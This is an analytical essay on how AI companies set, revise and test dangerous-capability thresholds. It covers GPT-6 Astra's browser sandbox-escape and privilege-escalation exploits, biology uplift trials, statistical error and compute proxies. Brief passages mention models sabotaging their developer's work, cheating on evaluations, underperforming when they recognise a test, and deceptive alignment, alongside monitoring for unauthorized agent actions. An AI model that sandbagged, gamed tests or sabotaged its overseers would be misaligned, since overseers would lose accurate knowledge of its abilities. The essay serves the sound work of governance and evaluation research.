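OpenAI went from suspicion to a firm finding about GPT-6 Astra within a month. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including training and tests.

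On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold. This was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the company released it two days later.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which models had to turn 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running programs in web pages, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because Astra might have learned about old flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra took control far more often than OpenAI's previous model, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

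Experts also tested Astra on a browser and an operating system that had both been hardened. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous capability. But the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the main expert results concern one browser and one operating system. No test score determines when a few such successes become "many", so OpenAI had to use its judgement.

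The consequences were also less automatic than the framework suggests. OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, had noted that the responses to Critical capability were still unspecified.

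Astra arrived before OpenAI updated its framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework. By then it had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and was holding back its largest planned training run. It restarted that run on 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under tighter controls.

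In its September post, OpenAI required its safeguards to stop malicious users from developing attacks with Astra, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions that Astra takes without permission. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient. It is debatable whether this met the promise to halt, since the company defined the standard, judged its own compliance and restarted its largest run within a few weeks. The threshold still delayed parts of Astra's development and limited access to the model's most advanced cyber skills.

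### Decisions that a model was below the line

The same model was below OpenAI's Critical level for biology. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction as proxies for the ability to design new threats, and Astra fell short of the indicative score on all of them. It scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75 on predicting how well coronaviruses enter cells, and 0.528 against 0.600 on another test.

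OpenAI writes that setting the thresholds for the three newest tests was difficult. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change both the methods and the thresholds. The threshold of 0.600 on the closer test is also preliminary and based on expert guidance, and Astra would have passed if OpenAI had set it at 0.50.

Anthropic separates the two weapons thresholds in a similar way. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published in September 2026, treats that model as reaching the lower threshold, for weapons that already exist. Anthropic's policy then calls for protections at least as strong as ASL-3. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. If it had decided otherwise, it would have had to extend its protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon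 and advise policymakers on detecting them early.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. This is a serious limit on any finding that a model is below a threshold, because a company can be right about its current model and still learn too late that the next one is far more capable.

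In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But Anthropic (2026) added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, although its policy required such a report only above the threshold.

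### How the thresholds have moved

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current version has no threshold for entry-level research. A model that could do only a junior researcher's job would have crossed the old threshold but would be well short of the new one, which requires a model to replace the company's entire research staff or double the pace of progress.

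Part of the old duty survives in the policy's new, separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with disastrous effects. Anthropic reports on the abilities and tendencies of such systems. A company that wanted only to escape scrutiny would hardly have added this threshold. But it depends on how people use the model as well as what the model can do, so it doesn't simply replace the old one.

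Anthropic has reworded the automated research threshold twice since then. In April it clarified that it meant doubling the pace of AI progress, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In July it added that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but something else, such as a chip shortage, kept the overall pace the same. This applies even if progress would have collapsed without the tools. The company says it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it has found hard to define.

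It also revised the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, six months before the decision on Mythos 5.2. A March 2025 version concerned help to state programmes with moderate resources. The current version concerns whether a model can take the place of a world-leading specialist for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. It is hard to say which is stricter, because the newer version involves a weaker actor but requires the model to be more capable.

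OpenAI narrowed its list in April 2025. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. It also moved nuclear and radiological threats, along with models' ability to survive and replicate on their own, to a list of research topics with no High or Critical thresholds. One reason it gave for the nuclear change was that nobody can study such weapons fully without classified information.

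Google's list has changed too. The entry for *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research as the areas covered in May 2024. By February 2025, according to AGORA's entry for *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, Google had organised its levels around misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model conceals aims that its developers did not intend. The tracked levels of 2026 made the framework stricter, because they start extra work earlier.

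Companies have also changed what they promise to do at a threshold. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It now separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow if other companies don't. It does promise to delay in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

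Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. OpenAI may similarly relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and find that the overall risk did not meaningfully rise. Both companies define their thresholds in absolute terms, but how they respond when a model crosses one can depend on what competitors do.

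### Moving the goalposts or learning from evidence

Critics charge that companies change their own thresholds when a model gets close to them. The clearest example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyber skills. The final policy, published in August, omitted the thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports this sequence. It does not prove a motive, but xAI would find it hard to explain the change as better science. Anthropic's change of February 2026 raises the same suspicion because it came just after the company said it was struggling to show that a model was below the threshold.

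The companies can reply that their early definitions were guesses and that keeping unworkable rules wouldn't make anyone safer. In 2023 nobody had tested a model anywhere near these levels. Anthropic first made the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously a trigger for stronger protections. It later concluded that the level it had chosen didn't justify those protections, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. It also dropped a required sixfold safety margin between tests and the threshold, because the science was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

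This reply is most convincing when a company makes the change well before a decision and explains what it learned, and weakest when it removes a threshold after a model has passed it. Companies could help readers distinguish these cases by judging each new model under both the old and the new wording for a year or so. If the results differed, readers would know the revision had changed the outcome.

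OpenAI's handling of Astra counts against the most cynical view of thresholds that developers set for themselves. The company had said it would revise its framework before reaching Critical, and it could have raised the threshold. Instead, it applied the 2025 definition and announced that Astra met it.

Another objection is that a company decides which dangers get a threshold. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz complains that the framework applies only to specific threats that OpenAI can name and measure. A danger that is unexpected or builds up slowly would not qualify. The objection also applies to any government list of dangerous capabilities, although a legislature would have to debate the omissions in public.

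### How outsiders score the policies

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI compared 12 companies' policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One researcher gave each policy an initial score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, with a second researcher covering governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

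Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does.

Companies scored worst on thresholds. In the group on analysing risk, which covers how companies set and justify thresholds, even the combined best practice scored only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The policies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so outsiders cannot tell whether a threshold is set at the right level.

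Promises to stop were also vague. METR, a group that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that eight of the 12 policies it compares include conditions for halting development plans. But Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps like pausing, and often left it unclear who would make the final decision.

These percentages rate written policies, so a company can score well while breaking its detailed promises, or badly despite good practices because its policy is short. The method also gives credit for having a threshold, regardless of whether it is set too high. The scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, which came third.

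A company's score depends heavily on what the assessment covers. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which looks at companies' wider safety work as well as their policies, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

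## How dangerous capabilities are measured and how large the errors are

Tests for dangerous capabilities range from lists of questions to controlled trials with human volunteers. The questions are quick and cheap, but answering them well is much easier than building a weapon. Trials measure something closer to the harm that worries officials, but they take months. OpenAI's experts tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability on a real browser, but the company judged its ability in biology partly by its scores on prediction tests.

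### Questions with an answer key

The simplest evaluations compare a model's answers with an answer key. One example is VCT, the virology test on which human experts scored 22%. In cybersecurity, testers might show a model 200 short programs and ask which contain a flaw. These tests are easy to repeat, and testers can give two models the same questions.

A right answer shows that the model can supply a piece of information, or at least pick it out. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 40% on average.

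*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that VCT and LAB-Bench, a similar set, cover factual knowledge and short digital tasks. Neither tests the manual skill that laboratory work requires. Experts also wrote many of the questions in technical language, yet people often use the scores to judge how much a model would help a novice, who might not know what to ask.

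The scores are still useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. A model that fails basic questions about viruses, despite a serious effort to get good answers out of it, is unlikely to guide anyone through making a virus.

### Practical tasks for the model alone

In a practical test, the model gets tools and a goal. The hypothetical model Alder had to break into 50 practice networks, and Astra had to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. Scoring is fairly easy in cybersecurity because a program can check whether an attack works.

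*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the testing group METR runs such tests. Its staff connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. They try scaffolds on a small set of tasks and fix any spurious failures. Then they run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set. Afterwards they check whether the model had a large enough budget and whether it cheated by getting the score without doing the task. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

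Unlike most real work, each of METR's tasks is self-contained and has a clear criterion for success. In follow-up research, METR found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. Practice networks can be misleading in a similar way. Alder's testers know that each network has a way in, and there may be no defenders watching. Alder's score therefore doesn't show how it would do against a hospital whose staff notice an intruder.

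In biology, a model working alone can't do the laboratory steps, so testers have to use tasks that can be done on a computer, such as the one in which Astra predicted how well coronaviruses enter cells. A good result on that task is evidence that the model could help design a virus, but it is little evidence of whether the model could help someone grow one.

### Experts trying to bring out the danger

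In red-teaming, experts try to get a model to do something harmful, choosing each step based on the result of the last. They can therefore find abilities that nobody has written a test for. Red-teaming of Astra produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Working attacks are about the strongest evidence of a cyber capability there is, because another team with the same software can run them again.

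Red-teaming is less conclusive in biology. An expert might ask a model for a plan to grow a dangerous virus and judge that the plan would work, but nobody should carry it out to check. The expert's own knowledge may also have improved the plan. Hong and colleagues note that trained users can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while novices may be unable to do either. A virologist could therefore get a good plan from a model that would have misled a beginner.

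The result also depends on how good the experts are and how long they have. If they find nothing in a week, there might be nothing to find, or they might have needed more time. Outsiders usually can't tell which. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

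Measuring uplift requires a comparison group that works without the model. A successful red-teaming exercise doesn't measure uplift, because the experts might have succeeded without the model too.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind from June to August 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone first had four hours of training in using such models.

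Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers treated three of these as the core: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a type that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. They gave participants goals but no instructions, and an inventory that mixed the right materials with irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

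Few people finished the core sequence, four with access to the models and five without it. The table shows the main results. A ratio above 1 favours the group with the models.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Grew the cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
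| Grew the cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Success at a typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The researchers had preregistered the outcome in the first row as the main one, and the difference was not significant (P = 0.759). The interval is so wide that the data are compatible with the models having cut a novice's chance of finishing by three-quarters or having more than doubled it.

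The other results slightly favor the models. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was significant among all 153 participants. They also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks, a larger share of the group with models got that far. The researchers' pooled estimate gives an 85.5% probability that the models help with a typical task. But they chose that analysis after the trial, because so few people had finished. It is therefore weaker evidence than a result on the registered outcome would have been.

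The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the share of novices who succeeded from 6.6% to about 12%. By a standard formula, the trial would have needed more than 600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

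So the trial is poor evidence that the models made no difference, but better evidence against a dramatic effect, because the estimate for a typical task makes anything above 2.6 times unlikely. Even this applies only to novices using mid-2025 models in a fully equipped laboratory, who didn't have to obtain materials or join the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

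Such trials are also too slow for decisions about a particular release. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model while the participants were still working, and the results appeared the following February. The laboratory work alone took longer than the 30 days of early access in Trump's order.

### Why the laboratory results were so much weaker

The researchers had picked these models for their high scores on biology tests, including VCT. Leading models already outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

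One explanation for the gap is that question sets leave out the physical side of the work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

Another is that novices couldn't tell when the models were wrong. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. People who used the models made their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

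The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. More skilled users might have done better. But participants who used the models more were no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

Because of this gap, the choice of test can affect a designation more than the choice of threshold. Suppose one government designates every model that beats experts on virology questions, and another designates models that at least double the share of novices who can produce a virus. The first government would probably have designated several of the models used in the trial, but the second could not have decided, because a doubling falls within the trial's uncertainty interval.

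A threshold on question scores can still serve as an alarm that takes little effort to run. Anthropic, for example, added protections to Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model would significantly help a novice. But officials should expect false alarms about how much a model helps novices, and they would need different evidence about trained biologists, who might get more out of the same model.

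### Chance errors near a threshold

Even a well-chosen test can put a model on the wrong side of a line by luck. Suppose a model qualifies if it solves at least 50 of 100 independent tasks. Alder's true success rate is 45%, meaning the share it would solve if testers had an endless supply of similar tasks. The standard error of its score is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 percentage points. The threshold is only one standard error away, so Alder will land at or above it about 18% of the time. A model with a true rate of 55% will fall below it about 13% of the time.

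With 400 tasks and the same 50% threshold, the chance of wrongly designating Alder drops to about 2.5%. But adding tasks reduces the error this much only if the tasks are different from one another. If the testers have only 20 flaws and have put each into five similar programs, a model that can exploit one copy can probably exploit all five. The test then has, in effect, about 20 independent tasks, and the chance of error rises to about 41%.

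A cautious government could set the passing score below the level of ability it cares about. If it designates every model that solves at least 42 of the 100 tasks, it will miss only about 4% of models whose true rate is 50%, but it will also designate a model like Alder, with a true rate of 45%, about 76% of the time. Changing the passing score reduces one of these errors by increasing the other, so reducing both at once requires a better test.

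A company can also exploit chance by giving its 55% model three separate tests and reporting only the lowest score, which gives the model about a 35% chance of avoiding designation. A rule can prevent this by fixing the number of tests in advance and requiring the company to report every result.

These calculations account only for chance. If a third of the answers in the key are wrong, or the practice networks are much easier than real ones, adding more of the same tasks will narrow the margin of error around an estimate that is still wrong.

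### How many tries, and with which tools

A model that fails a task on almost every try can still solve it if given enough tries. If it succeeds on 5% of independent tries, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. The table also shows the result for a model that succeeds on 1% of tries.

| Tries allowed per task | Solves it at least once, at 5% per try | Solves it at least once, at 1% per try |
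|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 14 | 51% | 13% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 200 | Over 99% | 87% |

If the threshold is 50% of tasks, the model in the middle column is expected to fall just short with 13 tries and just pass with 14. A law that specifies only "50% of the tasks" lets whoever runs the test choose the number of tries, and so decide whether this model qualifies.

In practice, repeated tries at a task are not fully independent. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More tries would mostly help with the mixed tasks. But six runs are too few to be sure that a model can't do a task, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all six about 74% of the time.

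The tools can matter as much as the number of attempts. Alder's score rose from 4 networks to 31 once testers made a serious effort, and it might rise again with a better scaffold, a larger budget for each attempt or further training on successful attacks. Testers usually stop when they run out of time or ideas, so a score is best read as the most they got the model to do.

The right amount of effort to put into testing a model depends on who might misuse it. An extortion gang might spend a few thousand dollars on Alder, while an intelligence service could spend millions and hire specialists. A usable threshold would have to specify the people, tools, budget and number of attempts to be used in testing. Otherwise two competent laboratories could test Alder honestly and disagree about whether it meets the threshold.

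### The best a model can do and what it does reliably

Most capability tests reward occasional success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much failure this hides, using 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. With several chances, all five solved every group at least once. But they averaged 85.8% when credit was given only for consistent success across repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between occasional and consistent success ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

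The test was built around questions that at least one of five existing models had got wrong, so models appear less consistent on it than they would on a random sample of easy questions. None of the questions concerned dangerous skills, but the two kinds of score, one for the best a model can do and one for what it does every time, apply equally to hacking and biology.

Which measure matters for misuse depends on how easily the user can recognise success and how serious a failure is for them. Somebody looking for a flaw in a browser can test each attempted attack on their own computer and discard 49 failures. A model that succeeds on 5% of tries is very useful to that person, so testers should measure its best performance.

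A novice growing a virus might not learn for days that an instruction was wrong, and every failure uses up time and materials. If a plan has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan is right only about 36% of the time. Reliability matters much more in this kind of work, at least for users who can't spot the errors themselves. It also matters for an intruder on a live network, where one clumsy attempt could alert the defenders.

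A designation based on best performance will therefore cover some models that would be of little use to a novice biologist. That is acceptable in cybersecurity, where attackers can often check the results themselves. In biology, reporting both scores would be more informative.

### Time horizons

A score of 50% means little to anyone who hasn't seen the tasks. METR offers a more intuitive unit, the time a skilled person needs to do the same work. It pays people to attempt most of its tasks, runs the model on the same ones, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The curve has roughly the form

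p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time, h is the model's "50% time horizon", and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the measure covers some dangerous skills but not biology.

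In March 2025, the longest tasks that AI models could finish were ones that take a person about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

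The figure for any one model is much less certain than the direction of the trend. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a government had set a threshold at 8, 24 or 48 hours, that estimate couldn't have shown whether the model was above or below it.

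Some of the uncertainty comes from measuring how long people take to do the tasks. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that changing how the human times are treated moved the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

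The choice of tasks affects the trend too. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Equal multiples of the horizon don't represent equal gains in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. These data give treaty drafters no support for assuming that every doubling adds the same amount of danger.

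Naam (2026) makes a harsher criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The tasks and standards differed, so these ratios don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, but they are a good reason not to interpret a horizon of a working week as the ability to do any job that takes a person a week. METR itself warns that its tasks need less background knowledge than most professional work.

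### Abilities that are getting harder to measure

Tests can no longer measure improvement well once the best models solve nearly everything in them. METR's task set for Opus 4.6 included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, leaving little room to measure a more capable model. By May 2026 METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and it has since added longer tasks.

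Replacing a test gets more expensive as models improve. If METR timed two skilled people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, it would have to pay for 3,200 hours of work, plus the cost of designing the tasks. The alternative is to estimate the human times, and Faisal reports that most of the times in the new set are estimates.

Cotra also doubts that the unit makes sense for very long tasks. A project that takes one person a month usually divides into parts that several people, or several copies of a model, can do at once, so a model that is good at 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of almost any length.

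A test on which the best models score near the maximum can still show that a model has crossed a fixed threshold. If the threshold is solving eight-hour hacking tasks and a model solves all of the ones in the test, it has crossed the threshold. Testers need a harder test only for a higher threshold, or for a relative one that requires them to rank the best models.

Work without a checkable answer is harder to test. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at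 real work?*, a study at the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the group's standard for employees, including the two that lead its general index of capability.

Tasks like these matter for the companies' thresholds on automated AI research, since a researcher has to decide which questions are worth pursuing. But few such tasks exist, and people have to grade the answers by hand, so testers know much less about how quickly this ability is growing than about how quickly coding ability is.

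A model can also score well because it has memorized tasks and solutions that leaked into its training data. To avoid this, OpenAI tested Astra on newly published browser flaws. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and published only about a fifth of them. METR keeps some tasks private and runs open-weight models on them only through hosting services that don't retain the data.

Errors can also go the other way, because models may score below their ability when they recognise that they are being tested.

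### Showing an ability and showing its absence

Testers can establish that a model did a specific thing under stated conditions. If Alder breaks into a hardened server once, and another team confirms that the attack works, Alder has that ability. Even a thousand earlier failures would only show that the ability is unreliable. Testers can also establish that one model is better than another at a set of tasks, if both had the same tools and the difference is much larger than the chance error.

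Testers can establish much less from a model's failures than from its successes. If Alder fails a task on 50 independent tries, its true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row, and the result would apply only to that task with those tools and prompts. An attacker needs only one method that works, and might find it by using a better scaffold or training the model further.

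Outsiders also can't be sure that the company is honest. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and at the highest level auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. An auditor can check a working attack without trusting the company much, but when told that a model failed every test, the auditor has to trust that the company supplied the right model and tried hard to get it to succeed.

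The difference between the two kinds of finding is smaller in biology. Testers can easily show that a model answers questions about viruses, but they need a large trial to show that it helps novices make a virus. An eight-week trial of 153 people could not establish either that a model helps novices a lot or that it hardly helps them.

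## Compute, general scores and company size as stand-ins for capability

A government can't run a laboratory trial, or even a serious set of hacking tests, on every new model, so lawmakers concerned about dangerous capability often start with a stand-in measure. A useful stand-in tends to rise with capability and is easy to measure. A company knows it before training ends, while it can still change its plans, and an outsider can check it without relying on the company's word.

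Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and say that a clear statement of a policy's goals can guide their design. A rule might require companies to disclose their safety practices, report harmful incidents or allow outside assessments. Publishing a safety policy costs little, so it matters less if a disclosure rule covers some harmless models. Needless coverage is a bigger problem with outside assessments, which cost more, so one threshold may not suit both requirements.

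### How to estimate training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is

C = 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

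A company that trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses about

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is just under the threshold of 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act. With 20 trillion tokens the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over it. The formula ignores what the text is about, so the extra 5 trillion tokens could be virology papers or recipes.

Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and N is then the number in use. A model with a trillion weights that uses 50 billion for each token needs half as much compute as the 100-billion-parameter model on the same text.

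An inspector can also estimate compute from the hardware. Suppose a company rents 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and keeps them running at 40% of that speed for 30 days. The total is about 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company declares half as much, the inspector can find the discrepancy in the data-centre operator's records. The inspector has no such second source for checking a company's claim that its model failed a hacking test.

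### Compute as a first filter

A developer has to budget for chips months ahead, so a regulator can learn of a large model before training starts, in time to require better security for the weights.

A compute threshold also exempts most of the industry. Few companies can afford 10²⁵ operations, and nobody performs that many by accident. A university laboratory can usually tell without legal advice that the rule doesn't apply to it.

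Large differences in compute still predict differences in ability. A general-purpose model trained with 10²² FLOP is very unlikely to match one trained with 10²⁶ by the same methods. If a compute threshold only decides which models to test, some errors are acceptable, because a harmless model above the threshold can pass the tests and be exempted. Dangerous models below the threshold are the greater problem, since nobody has to test them.

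### Capable models below the threshold

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose they cut the compute needed for some skill by two-thirds every year. A skill that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is below the EU threshold.

Figures from Anthropic suggest that the link between compute and ability has become much weaker. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them with much less. These include models that advanced the frontier of AI ability, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The totals include training after the first stage,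 as the pseudonymous commentator backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

Several leading models were therefore below the 2023 American threshold. McCandlish said relying on 10²⁶ alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. It expects the change to affect its own models more than most rivals', because it thinks it trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, but outsiders can't check the comparison while other developers keep their compute secret.

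McCandlish referred only to "most" models, and a reply to backslashN points out that the strongest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶. If so, that threshold would still cover Anthropic's best models but miss slightly less capable ones.

Smaller models can be very capable too. Bommasani and colleagues included Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, in their list of noteworthy frontier models in March 2025. Alibaba gave a figure of 18 trillion training tokens for the underlying family of models. If that figure applies to QwQ-32B, its main training run took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold. The threshold also misses specialised models such as Cedar, the hypothetical virology model.

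The formula covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and a training program rewards good answers. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per weight for each token. If the model that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts, this adds 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on a fifth of those tokens adds another 6 × 10²³ and brings the total to 1.06 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU threshold.

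A regulator can count this extra compute, as the EU's guidelines do. But adding it to the rest gives every operation equal weight, even though a small amount of reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's ability to solve problems. The total also leaves out compute used while people run the model. Alder's testers raised its score partly by allowing it ten attempts at each network, which didn't change its training compute.

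A lower threshold would catch more of these models, but it would also cover more models like Birch, the weak all-rounder trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 2.5 × 10²⁵ would happen to separate Birch from Alder, the far more dangerous model trained with 3 × 10²⁵. But if Alder's company had found a way to train the same model with 2 × 10²⁵, no compute threshold could separate the two.

### Perplexity

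One alternative is to measure how well a model predicts text, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over a text not seen in training.

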